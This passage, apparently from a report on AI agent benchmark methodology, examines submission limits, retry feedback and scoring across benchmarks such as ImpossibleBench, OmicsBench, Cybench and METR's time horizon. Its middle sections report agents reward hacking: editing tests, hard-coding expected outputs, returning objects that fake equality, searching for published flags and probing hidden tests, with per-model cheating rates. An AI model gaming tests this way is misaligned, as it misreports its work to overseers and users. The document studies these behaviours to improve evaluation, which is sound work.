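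Suppose DeepSeek would have reached 63% if it had known it had only one submission. Raising the limit from one to three would then add 3.4 points to its score, instead of the 6.7 estimated from the records. The records could also understate the gain, because an agent with a single submission might keep checking until its budget runs out, much like the reviewer that never approved an answer.

The forced-submission run offers indirect evidence on the value of checking. With the reviewer in charge, the team could work through several rounds before its first submission. With forced submission, its first answer went to the scorer after one round. The first graded answer was correct on 309 of 400 problems with the reviewer in charge and on 307 with forced submission, so the extra rounds seem to have done little to improve first answers on these problems. However, the agents had the same instructions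 under both rules and didn't know that the software would submit every answer, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it knows it can retry.

OmicsBench includes runs of the same agents on the same tasks with one submission allowed and with three, but these can't isolate the effect either. The instructions that Shaked and Nagisetty print don't mention retries, so an agent would learn about them only after its first rejection. It might then become less careful, but its files and conversation would also differ from those of an agent that never had a retry, and either difference could change its first answers after that.

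A direct experiment would change one sentence in the instructions. The evaluator would randomly assign fresh runs of each task to two groups, truthfully telling the agent that it has one submission in one group and three in the other. The model, tools, token budget and feedback rules would be the same. The main measurement would be the success rate of the first submission, which comes before any feedback, so only the stated limit could cause a systematic difference between the groups. The evaluator would also record how many tokens the agent used and how many of its own tests it ran before that submission, to see whether agents with three submissions checked their work less.

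A third group that is allowed three submissions but not told the limit would show how agents behave on benchmarks whose instructions don't mention retries.

If about 60% of first submissions succeed, the experiment would need roughly 1,500 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Comparing the groups task by task would reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks would no longer add noise.

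## Guessing and cheating when wrong answers can be retried

When an agent can retry wrong answers, its score can rise without any gain in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The agent may guess again and be right, or it may cheat by satisfying the scorer in a way the instructions forbid.

### Answers that agents can guess

Shaked and Nagisetty left 177 OmicsBench subtasks out of their retry analysis. The instructions for these subtasks list the permitted answers, and the agent has to pick one or more of them. Shaked and Nagisetty have only anecdotal evidence that agents tried one option after another, and they don't report how often it happened.

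Guessing is most likely to succeed when there are few possible answers. The table shows the chance of success for an agent that knows nothing and makes three different guesses. The gene example comes from OmicsBench and the others are invented.

| Answer format | Example | Chance within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One option from a list | Four options | 75% |
| A number within a tolerance | 0 to 100, accepted if within 5 of the true value | About 30% |
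| Named items sorted into two groups | Four genes, each rising or falling | 19% |
| Any combination of listed options | Five options, at least one of them correct | 10% |
| A random string | 16 random hexadecimal digits | Less than one in a billion billion |

Real agents usually know something about the question, so their odds are better than chance. In the gene example, the agent has to say which of four genes become more active as kidney cells enter a certain state. The state is named after one of the four, so an agent could reasonably assume that gene becomes more active. That leaves eight possible answers, and three different guesses include the right one 37.5% of the time. This subtask asks for groups of gene names rather than a choice from a list, so it probably stayed in the retry analysis.

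Partial credit makes guessing even easier, because an answer only has to be close to correct. An OmicsBench answer passes if it scores at least 0.7, partly because a stricter threshold would reject a list with a single extra or missing item. Shaked and Nagisetty warn that an agent could loosen a statistical cut-off until its list of genes passes, or keep submitting small variants of a rejected answer.

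Long random flags are hard to guess, but an agent with internet access may be able to look them up. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of 464 successful runs on Cybench's CTF tasks. In 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests. A limit on submissions gives little protection against looking up flags, because an agent that finds the flag online needs only one submission.

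### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

It is often hard to tell from a passing score whether an agent cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) therefore made tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. They took 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task.

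Each task has two altered versions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. For example, the correct answer for a certain input in one problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input, so the two tests contradict each other.

Under the instructions, the agent must follow the written task, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. To check the altered repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the new tests on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded a task if either one passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

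Agents could read and edit the tests, and they found four ways to pass:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognises the test's input and returns the result it demands.
- They returned an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with.
- They counted how often the test had called a function and changed the result on a later call.

An agent can pass a one-off task by recognising the input, but this is not enough for a conflicting task, which requires two different results for the same input. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting repair tasks. It passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, so the cheating rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of the rate on another.

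### More submissions, or a way to stop

By default, an agent in ImpossibleBench could submit up to 10 times per run and learned which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues also tested what happened without repeated submissions. These are the averages over their models on the repair tasks:

| Tasks | Single submission | Multiple submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, share passed | 80% | 83% |
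| Conflicting tests, share passed by cheating | 33% | 38% |

Repeated submissions raised both rates, but most of the cheating happened without them. This is plausible because the agent could run the tests itself and didn't need a rejected submission to learn that its code failed.

Some of the rise from 80% to 83% may also come from cheating, since agents could edit the original tests too. Zhong and colleagues used other language models to look for cheating in successful runs on those tasks. They read some of the flagged runs themselves and found that most were cheating, but they don't say how many of the extra passes involved cheating.

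Letting the agent stop and ask for human help affected cheating much more than the number of submissions did. The instructions told the agent to stop if a test was flawed, but the harness required it to keep working for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let it end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Success on the original tasks fell slightly.

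GPT-5 and o3 may have cheated partly because the harness gave them no honest way to finish. But the new option came with an instruction to use it when the task contained errors, and this reminder may account for some of the drop. Wording alone can greatly change how often a model cheats. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems under loose instructions and on 1% under the strictest ones, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed.

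### Newer models and the timing of cheating

These were 2025 models. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding, mathematical research and office work, found that frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of the conflicting repair tasks. The rate rose to 74% when the agent carried over notes it had written while correcting tests that really were out of date. Opus 4.1 had cheated on 50% of these tasks in 2025, but under a different harness, so the 29% doesn't prove that the newer model is less prone to cheating.

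In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three newer Claude models up to three submissions on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. Models from the same developer can therefore cheat at very different rates under the same submission limit.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that repeated submissions increase cheating because models turn to it after honest efforts fail. If so, cheating should tend to follow a long series of failures. But when Ghosh compared 55 runs with cheating to 305 without, all on one-off tasks, the number of consecutive failed test runs distinguished the two groups no better than chance. In 16 of the 55 runs, the agent had cheated in its first version of the code, before running any tests. The agent could read the tests from the start and presumably saw what they required.

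This is evidence against the idea that most cheating is a last resort, but failure could still have a modest effect. Ghosh planned the analysis after collecting the data, and the uncertainty is wide enough that an increase like the one from 33% to 38% could easily go undetected. The analysis also counts failed test runs, including those the agent started itself, so it doesn't show what would happen under a different submission limit.

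### Feedback that encourages cheating

The wording of feedback can also affect how often an agent breaks the rules. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Intervene* with a small model, Qwen3.5 Flash, on the LiveCodeBench tasks, using both original and conflicting tests. The agent could submit up to six times or stop and report a problem with the tests. After each failed submission, if the agent had tries left, the harness randomly sent either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules.

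The agent broke the rules more often after the encouraging notes. The estimated effect was larger when the agent had only one submission left than after its first failure. The notes were chosen at random, so they very likely caused the extra violations.

The evidence about the number of submissions left is weaker, partly because Sawarni and colleagues didn't assign that number at random. An agent reached its last submission only if it hadn't already passed, reported a problem or broken the rules, so those runs probably involved harder or contradictory tasks. The intervals around the two estimates also overlap. To find out whether having fewer submissions left makes an agent more likely to cheat, an experimenter would need to assign different limits at random.

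The experiment also compares a note that encourages cheating with a neutral one. It doesn't compare agents whose answers were rejected with agents whose answers weren't, so it doesn't show that an ordinary "incorrect" leads agents to cheat.

### One model with three scores

Once evaluators have found cheating, they must decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the treatment of runs with cheating:

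| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task rules out. Some of this cheating required more than one submission, because the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR doesn't say how much of the cheating was of this kind, so the differences between the three scores don't measure the effect of retries.

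Suppose a model makes 20 runs on long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats in 6 and fails the other 8. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 43% (6 of 14) if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating, and 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Dropping the runs is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on easy and hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping them left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

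The estimates are also fragile. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI, so a few runs on those tasks can change the estimates a lot. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model isn't far ahead of its competitors, which is a reason to doubt the 270-hour estimate.

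### Do the honest gains outweigh the cheating?

The main argument for allowing retries is that people work this way too. Zhong and colleagues allowed multiple submissions because competitive programmers and working agents refine their solutions after failures. Shaked and Nagisetty set the limit at three rounds, the number a scientist might tolerate before taking over from an agent.

The ImpossibleBench figures partly support allowing retries. With multiple submissions, cheating rose by 5 percentage points and success on the original tasks by 3, but the 5 points apply only to impossible tasks. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because of contradictory tests and the other 95 are sound. If the same averages apply, multiple submissions add about 2.85 passes on the sound tasks and 0.25 on the impossible ones, so cheating on impossible tasks accounts for about 8% of the gain.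 The two gains would be equal only if 37.5% of the tasks were impossible.

In the same example, cheating on the faulty tasks adds 1.9 successes, 1.65 of which would occur even with a single submission. Limiting agents to one submission would therefore remove only 0.25 successes gained by cheating, while removing more than ten times as many successes on sound tasks.

This calculation favours retries in two ways. It treats all the extra successes on sound tasks as honest, although some may not be. It also uses results from ImpossibleBench, where the agent can already see the tests, so it doesn't account for the information that repeated submissions can reveal about hidden tests, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

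The comparison with real work also has limits. A programmer's colleagues may read the code and notice that it handles one test input differently from the rest, while a test suite checks only the results. A scientist who sends an analysis back can explain what is wrong with it and look at what changed. OmicsBench's default feedback doesn't identify the error, and its scorer doesn't examine what changed. If the agent responds to a rejection by picking another option from the list without redoing the analysis, the scorer can still accept the answer, but a scientist who asked to see the new analysis would learn that the agent hadn't done one.

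## How published results on one benchmark differ in their settings

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from very different protocols. Cybench is a good example because many groups have used it and several describe their settings. It consists of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The joint testing exercise used Cybench with ten runs per task.

### Eight protocols for Cybench

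*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with two modes. In unguided mode, the agent gets only the task and can take up to 15 steps, each with one command or one answer. Its first answer ends the run. The agent also passes if the flag appears in a command's output, even if it never submits the flag.

In subtask mode, the agent answers a series of questions that lead up to the flag, such as which file contains the login details. It gets five steps and one answer per question, and moves on even if the answer is wrong.

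In June 2025, Inspect Evals' version of *Cybench* for the Inspect harness ended a run by default after three incorrect submissions or 30 messages. An action usually adds two messages, the command and its output, so the message limit was close to the original benchmark's 15 steps. A year later, this version had 39 tasks, because its maintainers had removed one over its licence. Its list of parameters no longer included either limit, so a reader can't tell from the benchmark's name how many answers an agent could submit.

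*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used the 39-task version with three submissions per run and averaged three runs. It limited the cost of each run instead of its length, in most cases to $2.10, and counted runs over the limit as failures.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the open coding model CWM and three other open models. Each model had ten 15-minute runs at each task, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded (pass@10). Meta chose this measure because a task often has several solutions and a real attacker can try more than once. For these tests, it also raised the temperature of Llama 4 Maverick from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so the ten runs could have been almost identical.

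*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes two protocols. The older one used 33 of the 40 tasks, with three long runs per task, and the newer one splits all 40 into 171 subtasks. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, makes several of the models he compares.

In the table, "not stated" means that the source's description of its protocol doesn't give the setting.

| Protocol | Tasks | Runs and score | Submission limit | After a wrong answer | Budget |
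|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, unguided | 40 | One run, or best of three | 1 | Run ends | 15 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, subtasks | 40, in subtasks | One run, or best of three | 1 per subtask | Next subtask | 5 steps per subtask |
| Inspect Evals, June 2025 | 40 | Share solved, number of runs not stated | 3 by default | Wording not stated | 30 messages by default |
| Inspect Evals, June 2026 | 39 | Share solved, number of runs not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
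| Kassianik and colleagues | 39 | Average of three runs | 3 | Wording not stated | Up to $2.10 per run |
| Meta | 40 | pass@10 from ten runs | Not stated | Not stated | 15 minutes per run |
| Mayoral-Vilches, older | 33 | pass@3 | Not stated | Not stated | 300 interactions, 245 minutes and $40 |
| Mayoral-Vilches, newer | 171 subtasks from 40 tasks | One run | 1 per subtask | Correct answer shown, then next subtask | 5 steps per subtask |

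A limit on submissions doesn't always limit the number of guesses. Kassianik and colleagues allow three submissions but accept any that contains the flag, so an agent could make more than three guesses by listing several candidates in one submission. This would rarely help with long flags.

### Which scores can be compared

Comparisons are safest between models tested under the same protocol in the same source. The four models Meta tested all had ten 15-minute runs on the same 40 tasks, so it is fair to compare CWM, which solved 10 tasks, with gpt-oss-120b, which solved 11, although a one-task difference is weak evidence that gpt-oss-120b is better.

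Zhang and colleagues' results show that the number of runs can change how models compare, even within one paper. In unguided mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks in one run and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. With the best of three runs, both solved 17.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead in the single run was two tasks, which may have been luck given how few tasks there were.

The ranking of the models also depended on the metric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags in unguided mode, while GPT-4o found the most with the help of subtasks, at 17.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of subtasks, 46.8%, but found only 10% of the flags in unguided mode.

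Scores from different numbers of runs can be compared in one direction at most. CWM's pass@10 was 25%, or 10 of the 40 tasks, so its pass@1 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if it solved each of those tasks in only one of the ten runs, to 25%, if it solved them in all ten. GPT-4o's 12.5% is within this range, so the two published scores aren't enough to tell which model was better in a single run. Llama 4 Maverick had a pass@10 of 17.5%, so its pass@1 in Meta's tests can't have been higher than that. But we can't tell from this how it would have done with 15 steps instead of 15 minutes.

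The gap can be even larger with more runs. According to Mayoral-Vilches, OpenAI reports pass@12 from 16 runs. Under the standard estimator, a task that a model solves in only one of 16 runs counts as 0.75 of a solved task in pass@12, because three quarters of the possible groups of 12 runs include the successful one. The same task counts as 0.0625 in pass@1.

More tries don't guarantee a higher score if other settings differ. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, who averaged single runs that could cost up to $2.10. It scored only 82% (27 of 33 tasks) under the older protocol of Mayoral-Vilches, which counted the best of three runs and allowed $40. The tasks, tools and harness also differed, and the number of refusals may have too, so no formula can convert one score into the other.

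The two subtask protocols look much more alike, since both allow five steps and one answer per subtask. But Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of subtasks solved in each task and then average over tasks, while Mayoral-Vilches divides the total number of solved subtasks by 171. If an agent solves both subtasks of one task and two of the eight subtasks of another, the first method gives 62.5% and the second gives 40%. Someone with the result for every subtask could calculate both, but the two published averages can't be compared directly.

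Rows in a single table can also have different limits. Kassianik and colleagues list DeepSeek v4 Flash at 86.4% and DeepSeek v4 Pro at 43.9%, but Flash had a limit of $2.10 per run and Pro had a limit of $0.75. When they recalculated Flash's score with a limit of $0.80, it fell to 76.1%. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks by about a quarter when their budgets are nearly equal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5% with the higher limit, which is below Flash's score at $2.10 but above its score at $0.80.

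### When a protocol stops separating the strongest models

Under Mayoral-Vilches's older protocol, the best systems' scores rose from under 20% to over 80% in two years. By then, the top two models had solved 28 and 27 of the 33 tasks. He concluded that the protocol no longer separated the strongest models, and he switched to subtasks with a small budget.

A generous protocol makes it harder to tell strong models apart on a benchmark sooner. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a single run and another has an 80% chance. With one run, their expected scores are 20 points apart. With the best of three runs, they score 93.6% and 99.2%, a gap of 5.6 points. On a benchmark with 33 tasks, that is less than two tasks, and luck can easily hide it. Several submissions within a run or a larger budget can have the same effect if they let the weaker model finish tasks that the stronger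 one solves immediately.

Stronger models can succeed in nearly every run they don't refuse, even without pass@3. In the results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of 117 runs and refused the other seven. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of 78 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in all 11. Because refusals counted as failures, the models' published scores were 94.1%, 65.8% and 9.4%, respectively, and mostly reflected how often they refused. The tasks they refused may have been harder, so these counts don't prove that they could have solved everything. But a higher submission limit could hardly have raised their scores, since they had almost no wrong answers to correct.

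Scores are further below the maximum under Mayoral-Vilches's newer protocol. His company's largest model, alias3-max, solved 96 of the 171 subtasks (56.1%), and Mistral Large 4 solved 93 (54.4%). With one run each, a difference of three subtasks doesn't show which of these two models is better either, but a better model could still score well above both.

A small budget also changes what the benchmark measures. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the subtasks in Mayoral-Vilches's tests, while the older Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of whole tasks in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. This gap doesn't mean that Opus got worse, because the first score measures how often a model can answer a question within five steps and without extended thinking, and the second measures how often it can find a flag for $2.10. Mayoral-Vilches could run only 38 of the 40 tasks with Opus 5.5 but still divided by all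 171 subtasks, which lowers its score a little further.

Tight submission limits can lower weaker models' scores towards zero, where the models become hard to tell apart. The small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 13 subtasks, and Bonsai 2, a much larger model compressed to a similar size, solved 14.

With a limit of one answer, a formatting mistake can also make an agent fail a whole subtask. The open model Kolibri-1 often wrote "answer:" in the middle of its reasoning, and the harness took the words that followed as its submission. This happened in 41 of its 50 wrong answers, and in 27 cases the subtask ended before the model had run any commands. When Mayoral-Vilches rescored the same runs and accepted only an answer on the last line, the number of solved subtasks rose from four to nine, and the score rose from 2.3% to 5.3%. A second submission might have let the model solve some of the others.

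### A turn limit that became a submission limit

Published settings can also differ from what the software did. The Inspect version of 3CB gives each task a limit on turns, where a turn is one cycle of acting and seeing the result, but its code passed this number to the react() agent as the submission limit.

If a task allows 20 turns, the agent should have had 20 cycles to find the flag. Because of the error, it could submit up to 20 answers and learn after each one that it was wrong, while the turn limit had no effect. It could keep working until it reached another limit, such as the time limit, which is currently ten minutes by default. Since the fix on 1 May 2026, the harness counts the cycles and ends the run at the limit, as the original 3CB software does.

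The error let agents submit more answers and take more turns than intended, and both would tend to raise scores. But Inspect Evals doesn't report scores from before and after the fix, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be small if agents usually found the flag within the turn limit and rarely submitted a wrong one.

GPT-4o's published score is 0.818 in the Inspect version and 0.73 in the original paper. This is weak evidence of the effect, because the difference is about one task out of 11 and the standard error of the first score is 0.116. Inspect Evals attributes the difference to prompts and to how the agent communicates with the environment. It doesn't date its result, so the 0.818 may not come from the faulty version.

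The changelog doesn't record when the error began. The react() agent had been the default only since 21 April, so its error affected the default set-up for at most ten days. The previous default agent may or may not have had the same problem.

Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a set of 13 CTF tasks from Google DeepMind, had a similar error, which its maintainers fixed on the same day. The code passed the message limit as the submission limit, so by default an agent could submit 50 answers, and nothing enforced the limit of 50 messages. The fix restored the message limit and returned the submission limit to react()'s default of one.

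Four days later, the maintainers corrected one of the tasks. It had asked for the administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, although the flag was the password itself. An agent with 50 submissions could try the password after the scorer rejected the hash, so a generous limit can hide a fault in a task. If an agent with only one submission gave the hash, its run ended and the task's fault was scored as the agent's failure.

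In both benchmarks, the switch to react() in April also added a reminder about the submission tool to the message sent to stalled models. Inspect Evals warns that this reminder may lead models to submit earlier. An early answer does little harm when the agent has 50 submissions, but it may make the whole run fail when the agent has only one.

### Separate limits, or no submission limit

By default, the Inspect version of InterCode ends a run after three incorrect submissions or 50 messages. The instructions also give the format of the flag, so agents should lose fewer submissions to formatting mistakes.

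Inspect Evals reports that, with these defaults and one run per task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73 of 78 tasks and GPT-5.1 solved 70. The gap of 3.8 percentage points is about the size of the standard errors, which are 2.8 and 3.5 points. On InterCode, too, these models score close to the maximum, but we can't tell how much allowing three submissions contributed without results under a stricter limit.

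InterCode results also differ in which tasks they cover. Inspect Evals leaves out 22 of the original 100 tasks because they need internet access. Google DeepMind left out a partly different set, the joint exercise used 79 tasks, and Wei and colleagues used 36. Two InterCode scores may therefore come from different tasks even if the submission limits match.

The CTF evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute described earlier had no submission limit. An agent that submits three wrong flags and then the right one would pass that evaluation, but InterCode's default settings would end its run at the third wrong flag, regardless of how much of the budget remains.

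## How to choose and report the settings

Several published guides give evaluators useful advice on repeated runs and budgets, but much less on how many answers to let an agent submit or what feedback to give on wrong ones.

### What the guidance covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It is voluntary and meant for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March. No final version seems to have appeared by early October.

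NIST's draft AI 800-2 treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single success may be luck. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task. The draft gives 500,000 weighted input and output tokens as an example of an agent's budget, according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026).

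In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its own guide, *Best Practice*. The guide does not cover agent evaluations and instead refers readers to the NIST draft, the research behind the Princeton comment, an example protocol from METR and a checklist for agent benchmarks.

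METR's (2024) protocol measures whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. An evaluator who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold runs every task once and calculates a confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either runs all the tasks again, correcting for the repeated checks, or treats the model as above the threshold. Under the protocol, the token budget should be worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the same task, and someone should read the failed runs to find out why they failed. The main protocol doesn't set a submission limit or specify what the model is told after a wrong answer.

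*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist with three checks on guessing. An agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer, the correct answer should be too complex to guess, and random guessing should rarely succeed. Another check is that the benchmark states the required answer format. These checks concern the answer, but the chance of guessing it also depends on the submission limit. To keep the chance of passing by blind guessing at or below 5%, a task needs at least 20 equally likely answers with one submission and at least 60 with three.

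McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined submissions and feedback more directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, got a partial score), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, the agent saw only "Your answer has been saved", and the run continued even after a correct answer. Each task had five runs per condition. To stop agents from submitting the same answer over and over, another model ended a run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning.

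Repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks. The verdict mattered most on two, a set of expert questions and a set of software repairs. The submission limit was the same with and without a verdict, so these results supply part of the comparison missing from the earlier experiments, but they don't test itemised feedback. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores depend on the protocol and ask evaluators to report their protocol choices explicitly.

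### Settings for different purposes

No single setting suits every evaluation, because an extra submission represents something different in each. The choices below are based on the evidence in earlier sections, not on any one guide.

| Purpose | Submissions per run | Message after a wrong answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on a dangerous capability | As many as a real attacker could make | What the attacker would learn | Success within the limit, and pass@k if the attacker can start over |
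| Expected performance in use | As many as the user would accept | What the user or system would send | Average success, with answers checked per success |
| Comparing models | The same for all | The same for all | Success at each submission |
| Reliability | Usually one | None | pass^k |

When a benchmark measures a dangerous capability, the settings should depend on whether a real attacker could try again and would know that a try had failed. Allowing many submissions and saying whether each is correct is realistic for cracking passwords offline, but a single submission may be realistic for attacking a live system. If the evaluator doesn't know which case applies, it is safer to allow many submissions with feedback, because a mistake would then overstate the danger rather than understate it.

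METR's protocol averages the runs of each task, so its score doesn't measure how often an attacker with several tries would succeed at least once. The submission limit can also affect the score. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluator adds up the average success rates of all the levels to get L, then converts L to a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. In one of METR's examples, the rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the first five levels and zero at the last two, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours.

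Suppose more submissions raised each of the four rates, which range from 94% to 10%, by six percentage points, about what the second and third submissions added in EvoLink-Bench. L would rise by 0.24 and the horizon would rise to 2.4 hours. METR suggests, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The same rise in L would move a model's horizon from 50 minutes to 70, which is above that bound.

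To estimate how well an agent will perform in use, the international network recommends testing it under similar conditions. An agent that issues refunds without supervision gets only one submission, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone can correct it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can send it back several times, but would write something like "the date is still wrong" rather than list the hidden tests it failed.

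A success rate doesn't measure the time that review takes. In EvoLink-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 7,197 submissions to get 3,237 accepted, so a person doing the scorer's job would have checked about 2.2 answers for each success. The Princeton University researchers say that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but inadequate when nobody does.

When evaluators compare models, testing them all under identical conditions conflicts with giving each one its best chance. The network advises always scoring every model the same way, but says prompts and model settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The wrong-answer message is part of the prompt, but it also passes on information from the scorer. If one model is told which tests failed and another is told only that its answer was wrong, the first gets more help with the task. The message should therefore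 be the same for every model, even when other parts of the prompt vary.

Giving every model the same submission limit isn't enough to make their scores comparable if the token budget is tight. With a limit of three, a model that uses most of its tokens on the first answer may never reach its second submission, while a model that uses fewer tokens per answer makes all three. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a large shared range of budgets. If the ranking of two models changes within that range, or between the first and third submission, the evaluator should report both rankings.

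pass^k shows how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated runs, which an average score hides. The Princeton researchers point out that a developer can target failures that always fall on the same tasks, but not failures that change unpredictably from run to run. A reliability test should normally allow only one submission in each run, because a second would hide these unpredictable failures. If the product itself includes an automatic check and a retry, the test should include them too, because the whole loop has to be reliable.

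### One submission or several

The best argument for allowing a single submission is that most users don't have a scorer. With one submission, the score is the chance that the agent's answer is right when the agent has to decide for itself when to stop. The limit also protects hidden tests, makes guessing least likely to succeed, and removes the need to choose what message the agent sees after a wrong answer.

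With a single submission, a formatting mistake can count as a complete failure, as in Kolibri-1's Cybench results. A company using the agent could correct the format with a line of code, so the low score would be a poor measure of how useful the agent is. Evaluators can reduce this problem without allowing retries by stating the format in the task, as Zhu and colleagues advise, and having the harness return a badly formatted answer ungraded, without counting it as a submission.

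One reason to allow several submissions is that people get second chances at work. Another is that the records are more informative. An evaluator can calculate success within one, two and three submissions from runs with a limit of three, but can't tell from runs with a limit of one whether the agent would have recovered from a wrong answer.

When agents are allowed to retry, their first-submission rate is only an estimate of the score under a limit of one, since they may check their work less. This is a reason to do some extra runs with a limit of one. A benchmark's verdict is also often better than the feedback available at work, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, which is a reason not to present the final success rate as expected performance in use.

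Another option is McFadyen and colleagues' "saved" message, which lets the agent revise its answer without being told whether it is correct. The evaluator must then decide which saved answer counts. If any correct answer is enough, the scorer still picks the best one after the run. If only the last answer counts, the score also measures whether the agent knows when to stop revising.

For a general benchmark whose answers are hard to guess, the better default is to allow a few submissions and tell the agent only whether each one is correct, provided the evaluator publishes the result at each submission. A single submission is better when answers are easy to guess, when telling the agent whether it is correct would reveal too much about hidden tests, or when a mistake in real use can't be undone.

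### Counting the wrong answers

A success rate is the same whether an agent submits the correct flag first or after two wrong ones. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) also counts wrong flags. Its benchmark puts 40 vulnerable web services on one machine, each with one flag, and the agent has to discover the services and decide which to attack. It measures precision, the share of submitted flags that are correct, and recall, the share of the 40 targets for which the agent submits the correct flag.

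| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 84.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 71.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 71.4% | 12.5% |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same recall and differ only in precision. Rani and colleagues counted one wrong flag for Opus, though they describe its precision as perfect in their discussion.

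The counts are too small to establish the trade-off that Rani and colleagues see between careful validation and broad exploration. An agent whose submissions are wrong 30% of the time would still get eight in a row right about 6% of the time, so DeepSeek's perfect precision could be partly luck. The two models with the lowest precision also share the lowest recall.

An agent can also easily raise its precision by submitting fewer flags. One that submits a single correct flag and then stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%, so both figures should be reported.

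An evaluator who needs a single number can subtract a penalty w for each wrong answer:

score = correct answers − w × wrong answers

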